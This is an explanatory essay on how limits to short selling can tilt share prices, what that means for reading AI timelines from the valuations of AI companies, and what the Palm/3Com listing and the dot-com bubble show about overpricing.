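# What one-sided markets can and cannot tell us about AI progress

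## How short-selling limits can tilt a price, and how a price becomes a forecast of AI

In a one-sided market, buying is easy but profiting from a fall in price is hard, costly or impossible. Houses and shares in private companies trade in one-sided markets. Stock exchanges are more balanced, because an investor who expects a share to fall can sell it short, which means borrowing the share, selling it, and hoping to buy it back for less. But short selling has costs and limits, and economists have argued since the 1970s about what happens to prices when those limits keep pessimists out.

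The argument matters for AI because investors have put very large sums into AI companies, and people often treat the resulting prices as a forecast. An AI timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches a stated level of ability. That level may be a modest milestone or transformative AI, meaning AI that sharply speeds up economic growth or endangers human survival. An AI developer's price may be high because investors expect powerful AI soon, or because doubters had no way to bet against the company. Investors may also be right about the technology but wrong about which companies will profit from it, or when. Overpricing, misjudging the technology and misjudging the profits are therefore separate errors, and evidence of one often doesn't show whether the others occurred.

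### How a short sale works

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, defines a short sale as the sale of a stock that the seller does not own or will borrow for delivery (*Investor Bulletin*, updated September 2026). The short seller keeps the difference if the price drops and they buy the stock back for less, but loses money if the price rises.

A short seller first has to find a share to borrow. Under the locate requirement in Regulation SHO, the SEC's rules for short sales, a broker needs reasonable grounds to believe that the share can be borrowed in time for delivery before accepting the order. No central exchange matches borrowers with lenders. According to the finance economist Owen Lamont's *Short Sale Constraints and Overpricing*, most of the lending comes from mutual funds, trusts and asset managers, which negotiate deals individually.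 Shares in large companies are generally easy and cheap to borrow. Shares can be very hard to borrow when the company is small, few institutions own them, or many people want to short them at once.

The short seller sells the borrowed share and leaves cash with the lender as security, usually 102% of the share's value in the United States. The lender earns interest on that cash, returns part of the interest to the short seller, and keeps the rest as the borrow fee, which traders quote as a yearly percentage of the share's value. In a chapter of *Short Selling* (Fabozzi, 2004), the economist Edward Miller reports what a large lender charged between April 2000 and September 2001. About 91% of shares cost an average of 0.17% a year to borrow. Most of the rest were scarce and cost 4.69% on average. For about six stocks on a typical day, the borrower received no interest and paid the lender as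 well. The fees for these stocks averaged 19%, and the highest, for the doughnut chain Krispy Kreme, reached 55%.

If the annual fee to borrow a share is 19%, an investor who shorts it at $100 loses about $4 even if the price falls to $85 over the year, as they predicted.

The hedge funds' trade association, MFA (2025), lists the other risks as unlimited losses, margin calls, the duty to pay the lender any dividends, and recall of the share at any time. A buyer who pays $100 can lose at most $100, but a short seller who sold at $100 loses $200 if the price reaches $300, and the loss keeps growing if the price rises further. As the price climbs, the lender demands more cash (the margin call), and a short seller who cannot provide it has to buy the share back at the higher price. Miller imagines a share at $101 that will certainly be worth $100 some years later. If it rose to $200 or $300 in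 the meantime, the short seller might have to close the position at a huge loss before the forecast came true. A short seller also has to close the position if the lender recalls the share and no other lender can be found.

Economists call these costs and risks limits to arbitrage, because they stop informed traders from correcting a wrong price. Some come from the short seller's own clients. In the foreword to Fabozzi's handbook, the fund manager Clifford Asness describes how hard it is to persuade investors to stay while the shares a fund has shorted go from twice to four times their proper value. Many professionals do not short at all. Miller cites a study in which charters or strategy rules barred 70% of investment managers from short selling, and fewer than a tenth of the others did any. An investor can instead buy a put option, a contract that gains value when a share's price falls,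 but puts are usually short-lived, and renewing them year after year is expensive.

Newly listed companies are harder to short for two further reasons. First, the float, the part of a company's shares that people can trade, may be small. A company may sell 5% of its shares to the public while founders, staff and early backers keep the rest. Second, a lock-up bars insiders and early investors from selling for a period after the listing, often about six months. They usually may not lend their shares either, so short sellers have to borrow from the small float. The market value that newspapers report is the price of the few tradable shares multiplied by the total number of shares, including those locked up.

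### What happens to a price when pessimists stay out

Miller argued in 1977, and again in Fabozzi, that optimists set the price when nobody can sell short. Suppose a company's fixed number of shares goes to investors in order, from the most to the least optimistic about what a share is worth, until none remain. The last person to receive any is the marginal buyer. The price has to be low enough to satisfy that person, and competition among the more optimistic investors keeps it from going lower. The opinions of less optimistic investors make no difference, since they own no shares to sell. Miller compares this to the art market, where most people might pay very little for a picture of a soup can and the price depends on the few who want it.

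Miller's example is a company worth $1bn, with 10 million shares at $100 each. If every holder takes 100 shares, 100,000 people can own the whole company, so the price depends on whether 100,000 optimists exist among many millions of investors. In a study that Miller cites, only 1.29% of mutual funds held the average American stock, and the figure was 7.09% even for the largest fifth of companies. The marginal buyer will therefore normally be much more optimistic than the average investor. More disagreement also raises the price when the average opinion stays the same, because the most optimistic investors become more optimistic. Even if investors' errors cancel out exactly, the shares will go to those who overestimated the company's value, which auction theorists call the winner's curse.

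Short selling would weaken the effect. Each short sale effectively adds a share to the supply, because the new buyer owns the share while the lender still counts it as an asset. With enough short sales, the optimists would run out of money. Lamont adds that obstacles to shorting are necessary for a wrong price but not sufficient. They explain why sceptics fail to act, but some investors must also be willing to hold an overpriced share.

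The possible error in a price grows with the time until events settle the question. Miller imagines a company that will close on a known date and pay out a known sum. Suppose it will pay $100 a share in ten years. Informed investors who want 10% a year will buy at any price under $39, so the price cannot stay below that. A private investor who shorts the share typically earns no interest on the proceeds, so the trade is profitable only if the price is above $100. Between those prices, an informed owner ought to sell, but an informed outsider has no profitable trade. If short sellers can earn 4% on the proceeds, the upper limit drops to about $68. For a payout two years away, the same rates give a range of $83 to $92. Disagreement about AI in 2040 can therefore cause much larger pricing errors than disagreement about next year's sales.

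Harrison and Kreps (1978), in *Speculative Investor Behavior in a Stock Market with Heterogeneous Expectations*, showed that a price can go higher still, past the valuation of the most optimistic investor. They call investors speculative if the right to resell a share makes them willing to pay more for it than they would to hold it forever. In their example, a share pays a dividend of 1 or 0 each period, nobody can sell short, and two groups of investors disagree about how dividends follow one another. To hold the share forever, group B would pay 1.45 after a period without a dividend and 1.91 after a period with one, while group A would pay only 1.33 and 1.22. But group A is more confident than group B that a dividend will follow a period without one. A member of group A can therefore buy after a period without a dividend, wait for the next dividend, and then sell at 1.91 to group B, which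 expects another dividend to follow. Group A values that plan at 1.75, so the price after a period without a dividend must be at least 1.75. This raises the resale price group B can expect, which lifts the price after a dividend to 2.03, and that in turn makes group A's plan more valuable. The prices settle at 1.85 and 2.08, more than either group would pay to hold the share forever.

Lamont gives a simpler version in which investors disagree only about when the truth will come out. Investors A and B both think the Nasdaq share index is worth 2,000, because it will end up at either 3,000 or 1,000 with equal chances. A expects decisive news at an intermediate date, and B expects nothing relevant until the end. A will pay 3,000 if the news looks good, and B will still pay 2,000 if it looks bad. Each can therefore expect to sell for 2,500 on average at that date, so each will pay 2,500 today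 for something they value at 2,000. Lamont notes that this account is testable, since holders in such a market would tell a pollster that the index is overvalued in the long run but unlikely to fall soon, and trading would be heavy because the premium comes from the hope of resale. A claim with the same final payoff that nobody could resell in the meantime would cost 2,000.

Diamond and Verrecchia (1987), in *Constraints on Short-Selling and Asset Price Adjustment to Private Information*, objected that these accounts ignore that every investor knows the pessimists are missing. They compare the market to a referendum in which people may vote yes or abstain but may not vote no. The restriction favours the yes side only if the threshold for passing stays the same. If everyone knows about the restriction, they can require more yes votes, and rational traders similarly allow for the missing pessimists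 when they read a price.

Their model has a share that will turn out to be worth 1 or 0 with equal chances. Some traders know which. Others buy or sell because they want to save or need cash. A dealer who sees only the record of trades quotes prices that break even on average. Suppose every other probability in the model is one half. With free short selling, an order to buy raises the estimated value from 0.50 to 0.75, an order to sell lowers it to 0.25, and a quiet period leaves it unchanged. If short selling is banned, half of the sell orders disappear and quiet periods become more common. A quiet period then lowers the estimate to 0.45, because some traders who know the share is worthless have none to sell. The average estimate, weighted by how often each event happens, is still exactly 0.50. The ban therefore doesn't push the price up on average, but it slows the traders' learning, especially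 about bad news, because a quiet period is a weaker signal than a sale.

In the same model, recorded prices can mislead people who look them up. No trades happen in quiet periods, so the record omits the moments when the estimate fell. The recorded trades in the example average 0.58. Diamond and Verrecchia conclude that the last trade overstates a share's value while trading has stopped, which is a problem for any company whose shares trade only every few months.

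Limits on shorting can even push a price down. *Asset Prices Under Short-Sale Constraints* (Bai, Chang and Wang, 2006) assumes that buyers dislike risk. If the missing short sellers only wanted to hedge some other risk, their absence raises the price, much as in Miller. If they had private bad news, the remaining buyers know less about what they are buying and pay less because of the added risk. When enough information is lost, this effect outweighs the upward pressure and the price falls.

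Which theory fits depends largely on why investors disagree. If some hold private information, a sensible buyer treats the absence of pessimists from the market as a warning. If they all interpret the same evidence differently, the buyer has no reason to defer to the pessimists, and Miller's result holds. Lamont notes a literature arguing that fully rational people cannot agree to disagree in this way, so overconfidence may be part of the explanation. Disagreement about AI timelines seems to come mostly from different readings of public evidence, which favours the theories of Miller and of Harrison and Kreps. But staff at the leading laboratories know things that outsiders don't, so the absence of pessimists is still some warning. The theories alone cannot give the size of the tilt, which has to be estimated from Internet shares around 2000 and from changes to short-selling rules.

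### From a price to a probability

Take a company that is worth $3,000bn if a given kind of AI arrives by 2030 and $300bn if it does not, with both sums in today's money. An investor who gives the AI a probability *p* values the company, in billions, at

300 + *p* × (3,000 − 300).

Suppose that investors' probabilities are spread evenly from 10% to 50% and that each investor has the same amount to invest. The average probability is 30%, which implies a value of $1,110bn. If nobody can sell short and the most optimistic fifth of investors hold every share, the holders' probabilities run from 42% to 50%. The marginal buyer's probability is 42%, so the price is $1,434bn, about 29% above the value at the average probability.

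An observer can run the formula backwards by subtracting $300bn from the price of $1,434bn and dividing by $2,700bn, which gives 42%. This matches the marginal buyer's belief but is 12 percentage points higher than what investors in general believe.

All of this assumes the observer knows what the company would be worth if the AI arrived, but nobody does. If the right figure is $6,000bn, the same price of $1,434bn implies a probability of only 20%.

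| Value if the AI arrives | Probability implied by $1,434bn (optimists set the price) | Probability implied by $1,110bn (average opinion sets the price) |
|---|---|---|
| $2,000bn | 67% | 48% |
| $3,000bn | 42% | 30% |
| $6,000bn | 20% | 14% |
| $10,000bn | 12% | 8% |

Moving across a row shows the effect of the missing short sellers, and moving down a column shows the effect of doubt about the payoff. In the $3,000bn row, the short-sale bias changes the implied probability by 12 points, while doubling the payoff changes it by 22. The company's value without this AI also matters. If it would still be worth $1,000bn because its existing products sell well, then a price of $1,434bn implies a probability of 22% even with the original $3,000bn payoff. Two observers could therefore agree on how far the market is tilted and still draw very different forecasts from the same price.

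Now suppose that only a quarter of the shares trade (the float), so that a twentieth of investors can hold all of them. The marginal buyer then believes 48%, and the reported market value is $1,596bn. When the lock-up ends and the remaining shares can also be sold, the market value falls 10% to $1,434bn, although nobody has changed their mind about AI. The sellers need not be pessimists. Miller points out in Fabozzi that a founder whose whole fortune is in one company may sell to spread the risk, and the price still has to drop to attract new holders.

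The most optimistic investor in the example puts the probability at 50%, which supports a price of $1,650bn. The price might reach $1,800bn if buyers pay extra for the chance to sell later to someone more optimistic, as in Harrison and Kreps. Running the formula backwards from that price would give a probability of 56%, which is higher than any investor's own estimate.

The example also makes the method look better than it is by fixing a date. A real share has no terms tied to 2030, so the same price could reflect near-certainty about AI in 2040 or a modest chance of it in two years. A timeline is supposed to distinguish between these.

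### Why a low price is better evidence than a high one

The AI-risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky used housing to explain the asymmetry in *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017). Someone who is sure that houses in a town cost too much cannot borrow a house, sell it and buy it back after the crash. They can only sell a house they already own or decline to buy one, so the price can stay too high even when plenty of people know it is too high. Yudkowsky calls such a market inexploitable, meaning that outsiders cannot make money from the error. If the houses were plainly too cheap, investors would buy them until they were not. *Housing Bubbles* (Glaeser and Nathanson, 2014) includes limits on short selling among the explanations of boom and bust that do not require buyers to be irrational.

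Miller makes the same case for shares. A buyer who hasn't borrowed can hold them through a slump without facing a margin call and wait to be proved right. In the extreme, one rich buyer can take over an undervalued company. News that might raise a price also spreads more widely, because companies and brokers have good reasons to advertise it and few reasons to advertise other news.

In the worked example, a price of $1,434bn shows that a fifth of the investors believe at least 42%. It shows very little about the other four-fifths, who might believe 41% or 1%. If the price were $600bn, the marginal buyer would believe 11%, and investors who hadn't bought would believe less than that, because anyone who believed 30% would value the company at $1,110bn and buy. A low price therefore puts an upper limit on what most investors believe, which a high price does not.

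The asymmetry depends on investors being able to buy shares, which they sometimes can't. A private company chooses its investors, so an outsider who thinks its shares are cheap may have no way to buy them.

Capital is a second difficulty, and probably a bigger one for AI. Miller's argument holds only if the combined purchasing power of informed buyers exceeds the value of the company. That is easy to imagine for a company worth $1bn, but for one worth $1,434bn it would take more than 14 million people investing $100,000 each. If a company were so large that four-fifths of the investors in the example had to hold it, the marginal buyer's estimate would be only 18%, and the price would be $786bn. That is well below the average opinion, even though the same ban on short selling pushed the price above it in the original example. A few people with short timelines, however well informed, cannot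 raise the price of the world's largest companies by themselves.

Buyers also have to care about the payoff. An investor who expects powerful AI to kill everyone, or to make everyone so rich that money hardly matters, gains little from owning the right shares when it happens. Such an investor might not buy a company's shares even if certain that they were underpriced by ordinary measures.

### Objections to reading timelines from share prices

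That last problem is the first of four objections that Chow, Halperin and Mazlish raised in January 2023, when they called trying to extract AI expectations from share prices "simply futile". Companies earn high profits from transformative AI only if the AI is aligned, meaning it does what people want. If it is unaligned, shares become worthless along with everything else. Suppose that in the worked example the AI has a one-in-three chance of being unaligned. The average value on arrival then drops from $3,000bn to $2,000bn, and the price of $1,434bn implies a 67% chance that the AI arrives, up from 42%. So fear of catastrophe makes a share price understate how likely investors think the AI is, while the short-sale limit has the opposite effect.

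One reply to this, in the discussion under *What does the stock market tell us about AI timelines?*, a post on s-risks.org, is that even if shares in Alphabet, Google's parent, became meaningless after a very fast takeoff, the consequences would be so enormous that investors who expected it would surely react strongly somehow. That seems right, but it leaves open which way shares would move. People who expect the world to end might spend their savings, which would affect other prices first.

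The second objection is that the companies may not keep the money even if all goes well. OpenAI then capped its investors' profits, and Chow and colleagues thought other companies might promise to share any windfall. They also thought it extremely plausible that a government would try to nationalise a company with transformative technology. Each possibility lowers the value on arrival and so moves the reading up the table.

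The forecast also depends on which share we look at. If investors expected transformative AI within a year, but only from a private company, no stock index would reflect that expectation.

The last of the four concerns interest rates. A share is worth its future profits discounted at some rate, roughly *P* = *D*/*r*, where *D* is the yearly profit and *r* the rate. A company that earns $100bn a year is worth $2,000bn at a rate of 5%. If AI doubles its profits and also doubles the rate to 10%, because people who expect to be much richer see less reason to save, the company is still worth $2,000bn. If the rate more than doubles, the share price falls even though profits have doubled. The size of the rise in rates depends on how willing people are to swap spending now for spending later, which economists dispute. Chow and colleagues cite the economist John Cochrane for the view that faster growth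 lowers share prices in the realistic case. They prefer to infer AI timelines from real interest rates, which government bonds reveal more directly.

One commenter under the appendix accepted nearly all of these points but thought the conclusion went too far. The commenter proposed comparing semiconductor companies with the rest of the stock market, because most chip makers are publicly traded, are hard for private rivals to displace, and gain whenever people expect more demand for computer hardware. Shares in the chip designer Nvidia had risen about 161% in the year or so since the commenter first suggested this. Comparing shares with one another answers much of the fourth objection, since a higher interest rate tends to lower all their prices. Large chip companies are also cheap to short, so the tilt that worried Miller should be smaller there than in a new listing or a private round. But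 chip makers earn money by selling chips, so their profits can rise sharply for years because customers expect powerful AI, even if those customers turn out to be wrong.

Another exchange in the same discussion shows how hard it is even to estimate how far a price should move. Microsoft was about to invest $10bn in OpenAI and was rumoured to receive at most $105bn in return. A commenter noted that Microsoft's shares traded at about ten times its revenue, and calculated that the deal could add $1,000bn, or about 60%, to Microsoft's value. When Microsoft announced the deal, the shares rose about 1%. But a second commenter pointed out that a multiple of ten applies to yearly revenue, and the $105bn would arrive over many years. Spread over ten years, it implies a gain of only about 6%, much of which investors could have priced in while the rumours circulated. A 1% rise would suggest that investors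 had little faith in OpenAI if the expected gain were 60%, but it supports hardly any conclusion if the expected gain was 6%.

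## Internet shares and the Palm listing, 1998 to 2000

Economists who think a price was too high usually have to defend their own estimate of the right price, which nobody can prove. The listing of Palm, a maker of hand-held computers, is a rare exception because for about two months in the spring of 2000, investors could buy a claim on the same Palm shares in two ways, at very different prices. Lamont and Thaler (2003), in *Can the Market Add and Subtract?*, measured the gap and explained why traders did not close it.

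### Palm and 3Com

Palm belonged to 3Com, a profitable company that sold computer network equipment. On 2 March 2000, 3Com sold about 5% of Palm's shares to the public. It planned to give the other 95% to its own shareholders before the end of the year, once the US tax authority approved. Shareholders would receive about 1.525 Palm shares for each 3Com share they owned.

A 3Com share was therefore a claim on 1.525 Palm shares plus a slice of everything else 3Com owned, including more than $10 a share in cash and securities. Since a share price cannot go below zero, 3Com should have cost at least 1.525 times as much as Palm. At the end of the first day of trading, Palm stood at $95.06 and 3Com at $81.81. These prices left the rest of 3Com with a value of

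81.81 − 1.525 × 95.06 = −63.16,

or about minus $63 a share. Across all of 3Com's shares, that came to minus $22bn for a business that made money.

By the same figures, buyers of 3Com paid at most $81.81 / 1.525 = $53.65 for each Palm share, even if they thought the rest of 3Com was worthless. Palm's own price was 77% higher. Subtracting $10 per 3Com share for the company's cash lowers that maximum to about $47, half of Palm's market price.

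3Com had sold only 26.5 million Palm shares, worth about $2.5bn at the closing price. At that price, all of Palm's shares had a reported value of around $50bn. The banks running the sale had first expected to charge $14 to $16 a share and ended up charging $38. Although 3Com's stake in Palm was now worth far more than planned, its own shares fell 21% that day, from $104.13. Lamont and Thaler suggest that people who wanted Palm had been holding 3Com because they had no other way to own it, and that they sold 3Com once they could buy Palm directly, leaving more sober investors to set 3Com's price.

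Newspapers explained the anomaly the next day, but it lasted two months. Palm was not the only case. Lamont and Thaler looked for every American company that sold less than 20% of a subsidiary between 1996 and 2000 and announced that it would give the rest to its shareholders. They found 18. In six of them, all technology companies, share prices clearly implied a negative value for the rest of the parent at some point, and in five of those six the anomaly lasted at least two months.

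### Why traders did not close the gap

In theory the trade was nearly riskless. A trader could buy one 3Com share for $81.81, short 1.525 Palm shares for $144.97, and keep the $63 difference. When 3Com distributed its Palm shares to its shareholders, the trader would pass them to the lender and still own what was left of 3Com. The main danger was that 3Com would cancel the distribution, which Lamont and Thaler thought unlikely.

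But the trader had to borrow Palm shares, and hardly anyone was lending them. The brokers and institutions that controlled much of the stock had generally agreed not to lend it immediately after the listing. 3Com could not easily lend its 95%, because it had not registered those shares for public trading and because lending them might have breached its directors' duties or cost shareholders the tax exemption. Individuals owned more than half of the remainder, and Lamont notes that brokers can typically lend shares only from margin accounts, which let customers borrow money, not ordinary cash accounts. Owners also sold quickly, and anyone who sold a lent share had to call it back. In the first weeks about 19% of the tradable Palm shares changed hands each day, though dealers' trades made up roughly half of that.

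Lendable shares appeared slowly. Two weeks after the listing, traders had shorted 19% of the tradable shares. A month later the figure was 45%, and in mid-July it peaked at 148%. The figure can exceed 100% because the buyer of a shorted share can lend it out again. As short sales added to the supply of shares, Palm's price fell relative to 3Com's. The implied value of the rest of 3Com turned positive when the company announced that the tax authority had approved the handover.

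Options on Palm began trading about two weeks after the listing, which let traders bet against the stock despite the shortage of shares to borrow. A put gives its owner the right to sell a share at a fixed price until a given date, and a call gives the right to buy one. Someone who buys a put, sells a call with the same price and date, and borrows money has a synthetic short, which pays off like a short sale but requires no borrowed share. Palm traded at $55.25 on 17 March. A trader could sell a November call with a fixed price of $55 for $10, buy the matching put for $23.63, and borrow about $52.75, with $55 due in November. The trader would then have $39.12 in cash. If Palm ended at $30, the put would bring in $25 towards the $55 loan, leaving $30 to repay. If Palm ended at $80, the trader would lose $25 on the call and owe $80 in all. In both cases the trader owes the price of one Palm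 share, as a short seller would.

A short seller who had found a Palm share to borrow would have received $55.25, while a synthetic short made with options raised 29% less. When shares are easy to borrow, traders keep the two amounts close together by shorting whichever is more expensive and buying the other. The gap for Palm therefore measures how much people would give up to avoid borrowing the share for eight months. For options expiring in May, about two months away, the gap was 14%. Gene D'Avolio, whose share-lending data Lamont and Thaler use, recorded a top borrowing fee for Palm of 35% a year, or only about 6% over two months. The rest of the gap presumably reflects the difficulty of finding shares and the risk of recalls and margin calls.

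Subtracting Palm's synthetic price values the rest of 3Com at $1.56 a share on 17 March, compared with minus $16.26 using Palm's market price. Options traders and 3Com's shareholders therefore roughly agreed about Palm's value, while people who bought Palm shares directly paid more. This agreement shows that Palm was overpriced, rather than 3Com being too cheap. Pessimists could make little profit, however, because puts on Palm already cost about twice as much as calls. Lamont made some money in the few weeks when the options were still mispriced, but the two economists suspect that an order for a few million dollars' worth of puts would have ended the opportunity.

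Lamont and Thaler argue that borrow fees do not justify Palm's price, because not every owner can collect them. A share that earns its owner 35% a year in fees may be worth more than its future dividends. But each short sale creates a new owner, so a company that has issued 100 shares always has exactly 100 shares whose owners are not lending them out. In Palm's case those owners held up to $2.5bn of shares, earned no fee, and could have bought the same payoff through options for 23% less.

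Lamont and Thaler think many of these owners were unaware of the cheaper alternatives. The heavy trading also fits Harrison and Kreps's account of buyers who hope to resell. The average investor in UBID, an online auction company among the six, held the shares for about two trading days, and someone who plans to sell within days has little use for a cheaper claim that pays off in six months. The data cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

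### The internet sector as a whole

The boom involved about 400 companies, and for most of them nobody could reveal a mispricing by subtracting one market value from another, as they could with Palm. From early 1998 to February 2000, internet shares returned more than 1,000%, and the sector grew to 6% of the value of all listed American companies. By the end of 2000 the gains had gone. In *DotCom Mania*, Ofek and Richardson argue that Miller's theory explains the whole episode, including the crash. They attribute the crash to the end of lock-ups, which allowed less optimistic owners to sell.

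They compare short selling in the shares of 273 internet companies and 3,946 others in February 2000, excluding shares priced under $10. The options test covers only the 114 internet companies and 890 others that had suitable options.

| Measure | Internet companies | Other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Shares sold short, as a percentage of all shares (mean) | 2.8% | 1.8% |
| Shares sold short, as a percentage of all shares (median) | 1.6% | 0.7% |
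| Interest that short sellers received on their cash (mean) | 4.33% | 5.41% |
| Interest that short sellers received on their cash (median) | 5.21% | 5.66% |
| Option pairs out of line with the share price | 36.0% | 23.8% |

Short sellers received less interest on internet shares than on others, in effect paying a higher fee to borrow them, but the gap averaged only about one percentage point a year and was less than half a point for the median company. That could hardly deter someone who expected prices to halve. Ofek and Richardson reply that the interest rate shows how scarce a share was, not the full cost of shorting it. Nearly half of the internet companies (46%) were among the tenth of all companies with the lowest rates, which they take to mean that short sellers had used up the available shares. That is plausible, but the data cover only the loans that lenders offered, so they cannot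 show how many short sellers were unable to borrow shares.

Ofek and Richardson also found that institutions held 26% of the median internet company and 40% of the median company elsewhere. The largest pension funds had 2.3% of their share portfolios in internet companies, which made up 4.4% of the market. Yale University was one exception, with internet companies accounting for 52% by value of the shares it reported holding directly. Across 293 internet listings, the median first-day rise was 125% when large trades, a sign of institutional trading, were relatively rare, and 27% when they were common. This fits the idea that enthusiastic individuals pushed up prices, but exciting listings would also attract more small buyers, so the influence may run the other way.

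The lock-up evidence is stronger because everyone knew the dates in advance. Ofek and Richardson followed 305 internet companies that listed between January 1998 and April 2000. Over the five days up to the end of the lock-up, the average share fell 4.1% relative to an index of internet shares, roughly twice the drop earlier studies had found in other industries. It fell another 3.3% over the following ten days. Insiders kept selling at about the same pace for at least six months, which suggests that their lower opinion of the shares affected prices gradually.

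Ofek and Richardson put the full effect of a lock-up ending at about 35% before the crash, but most of that figure comes from comparing the six months before the lock-up ended with the six months after. These shares beat the internet index by 0.23% a day before and by 0.01% a day after. The shares mostly stopped outperforming, so their owners did not lose 35% relative to other internet investors, and new listings might have stopped outperforming after six months anyway. The drop around the date itself, about 8.6% counting the ten days on either side, is better evidence of how extra supply affects a price.

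They then apply the idea to the crash. By the summer of 2000, lock-ups had ended on almost $300bn of internet shares, and the index fell from 1,030 to 430 between 1 March and 30 April as more lock-ups ended. The timing fits, but the researchers valued each month's released shares at that month's price, so part of the surge in the value of released shares in early 2000 reflects high prices. The sector also crashed only once, which makes it hard to separate the effect of lock-ups ending from that of anything else that changed that spring.

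### How a small float can feed a bubble

In the typical internet listing, a lock-up temporarily barred the sale of about 80% of the shares. Hong, Scheinkman and Xiong's *Asset Float and Speculative Bubbles* models how the number of tradable shares affects the price. Two groups of investors disagree about a share's value, and nobody can sell short. Both groups dislike risk, so each wants a bigger discount the more shares it has to hold. If *Q* is the number of tradable shares, one group needs a discount of *Q*/(*ητ*) to hold them all, where *η* measures its willingness to bear risk and *τ* measures how certain it feels about its valuation. If the disagreement is larger than that discount, the optimists own all the tradable shares and the price is their valuation minus the discount. If it is smaller, both groups own shares and the price is their average valuation minus half the discount.

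Suppose that optimists value a share at $100 and pessimists at $60, and that investors would require a $50 discount to hold every share the company has issued. If 20% of the shares can trade, the discount is $10.

| Shares that can trade | Price without short selling | Price with free short selling | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $90 | $75 | $15 |
| 40% | $80 | $70 | $10 |
| 60% | $70 | $65 | $5 |
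| 80% | $60 | $60 | $0 |
| 100% | $55 | $55 | $0 |

The overpricing shrinks as the float grows, because the optimists have bought all they want and the price has to fall until pessimists buy too. Once 80% of the shares trade, the ban on short selling makes no difference, although the two groups still disagree by $40. So the same enthusiasm can produce a large pricing error in one company's shares and none in those of another company that has sold more of its shares.

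The float also affects the resale premium that Harrison and Kreps described. Reselling is profitable only if the two groups later disagree by more than the discount, which is $10 with a 20% float and $50 when all the shares trade. A small float therefore raises prices even before anyone disagrees. Internet stocks made up 6% of the market's value but 20% of its trading volume, which fits the heavy trading that such resales involve.

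The model also gives a reason for prices to fall on a date known in advance. Each group believes its own reading of the news is right and assumes that the company's insiders, who know the business best, share it. Optimists therefore expect insiders to keep most of their shares. Insiders in the model have accurate beliefs, so they sell more than the optimists expected and the price drops. Hong and colleagues wrote the model with the internet crash in mind, so its fit with the crash is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be. The model also assumes that the investors willing to hold the share have a limited pool of money, so the effect of a larger float depends on its size relative to that pool. If the pool grows as fast as the float, a lock-up can end without a fall in the price.

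### Options as a way to bet against the sector

Battalio and Schultz, in *Options and the Bubble*, dispute that short-sale limits affected internet prices at all. They first question Ofek and Richardson's finding that 36% of option pairs were out of line with share prices. That finding relied on closing prices, so it compared option quotes from 4:02 pm with share trades made no later than 4:00 pm, and perhaps much earlier. When Battalio and Schultz checked option quotes for 14 internet companies from February 2000, they found that about 32% had changed during those two minutes, and the average change was 1.4%. Many of the mismatches could therefore be errors of timing.

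Battalio and Schultz's own data came from a large options dealer and recorded quotes to the second for the 14 internet companies and 35 others from 31 January to 7 June 2000, a period including the peak and the crash. At the end of each minute they compared the price of a share with the price of its synthetic copy. For the internet companies, 22% of the comparisons seemed to offer a free profit. If short-sale limits were the cause, the share should have been more expensive than the copy in nearly all of these cases, since traders can correct the opposite error just by buying the share. The errors split almost evenly, with 102,736 in one direction and 92,089 in the other. After they excluded quotes at which dealers had no duty to trade, fewer than 1% of the internet quotes still showed an overpriced share, a smaller proportion than for the other companies.

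They also calculated what a pessimist would have paid to bet against internet shares. A synthetic short raised 99.6% of what an ordinary short sale did, and 99.4% even on shares that were hard to borrow. For Palm in March 2000, the figure had been 71% with the November options. In the months before March 2000, a trader who built synthetic shorts on a mixture of the 14 companies could have tracked an index of 50 internet shares with a correlation above 0.95, at a cost of about 0.2%. The positions could also be large, since 5% of the daily trading in Cisco options was equivalent to shorting about 216,000 shares a day.

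The two sides studied different companies. The dealer collected the most heavily traded options, so Battalio and Schultz's sample consists of companies such as Amazon, Yahoo and America Online. It also includes Cisco, which Ofek and Richardson left out because it did more than internet business. Ofek and Richardson's 273 companies include many small and recent listings, and fewer than half had options usable in their test. Neither dataset contradicts Lamont and Thaler's, because a cheap bet against Yahoo would not have corrected the price of Palm.

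Battalio and Schultz's sample matters more by market value, though. The internet companies that Ofek and Richardson studied had a mean value of about $4.5bn and a median of about $1.3bn, so large companies made up much of the sector's value. If pessimists could bet against large companies cheaply, a shortage of lendable shares cannot explain most of the boom.

One result in Battalio and Schultz's appendix points the other way. They reran the closing-price test on a full month of data with their filters applied. Among internet options with more than three months to expiry, the share still cost more than its synthetic copy in 7.9% of pairs and less in only 0.4%. Timing errors should produce both kinds of gap about equally often, so the imbalance looks like a real cost of staying short for longer. But the first figure was also 7.9% for companies outside the sector, so this cost does not explain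 why internet shares in particular rose so far.

### Why informed investors may not push back

Pessimists may choose not to short even when shorting is cheap. Battalio and Schultz cite a study by Lamont and Jeremy Stein, who found that market-wide short selling and the volume of puts relative to calls both tend to fall as prices near their peak. If a shortage of shares to borrow had been the only obstacle, pessimists should have bought puts instead.

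Two investors who agreed on what internet shares were worth could have had opposite results from shorting them, depending on when they began. The internet index that Ofek and Richardson compiled stood at 200 at the end of November 1998 and 830 a year later. Someone who shorted $100m of it in November 1998 would have been $315m down after a year and $415m down on 1 March 2000. At the end of April, after one of the sharpest crashes in American history, the position would still have shown a loss of $115m. Someone who waited until November 1999 to short the same amount would have been $24m down on 1 March and $48m ahead two months later.

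Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny argued in 1997 that such losses matter most to professionals, whose clients cannot easily tell whether a manager is early or wrong. If the clients withdraw their money, the manager has to close the position just when it has become most attractive. Dilip Abreu and Markus Brunnermeier added in 2003 that the problem remains even for a trader with patient clients. No single trader can burst a bubble. It bursts only when enough of them sell, and none knows when the others will. A trader who thinks the others will wait does better by holding the overpriced share and trying to sell shortly before they do.

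*Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble* (Brunnermeier and Nagel, 2004) examines the shareholdings of some of the most sophisticated investors. It uses the quarterly reports that large American money managers have to file, covering 53 hedge fund managers from 1998 to 2000. It defines the technology segment as the fifth of Nasdaq companies with the highest prices relative to sales. These shares quadrupled in price in about two years, then lost more than half of the gain by the end of 2000.

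The hedge funds held a larger proportion of their portfolios in technology shares than the market as a whole did, rather than betting against them. The excess peaked in September 1999, six months before prices did. The funds tended to sell each share before it collapsed and move into others that were still rising. Their technology holdings beat comparable shares by about 4.5% a quarter, but they had no such edge outside technology. Investors who believed in the boom would be unlikely to time their sales so well, so Brunnermeier and Nagel conclude that the funds knew about the bubble and rode it.

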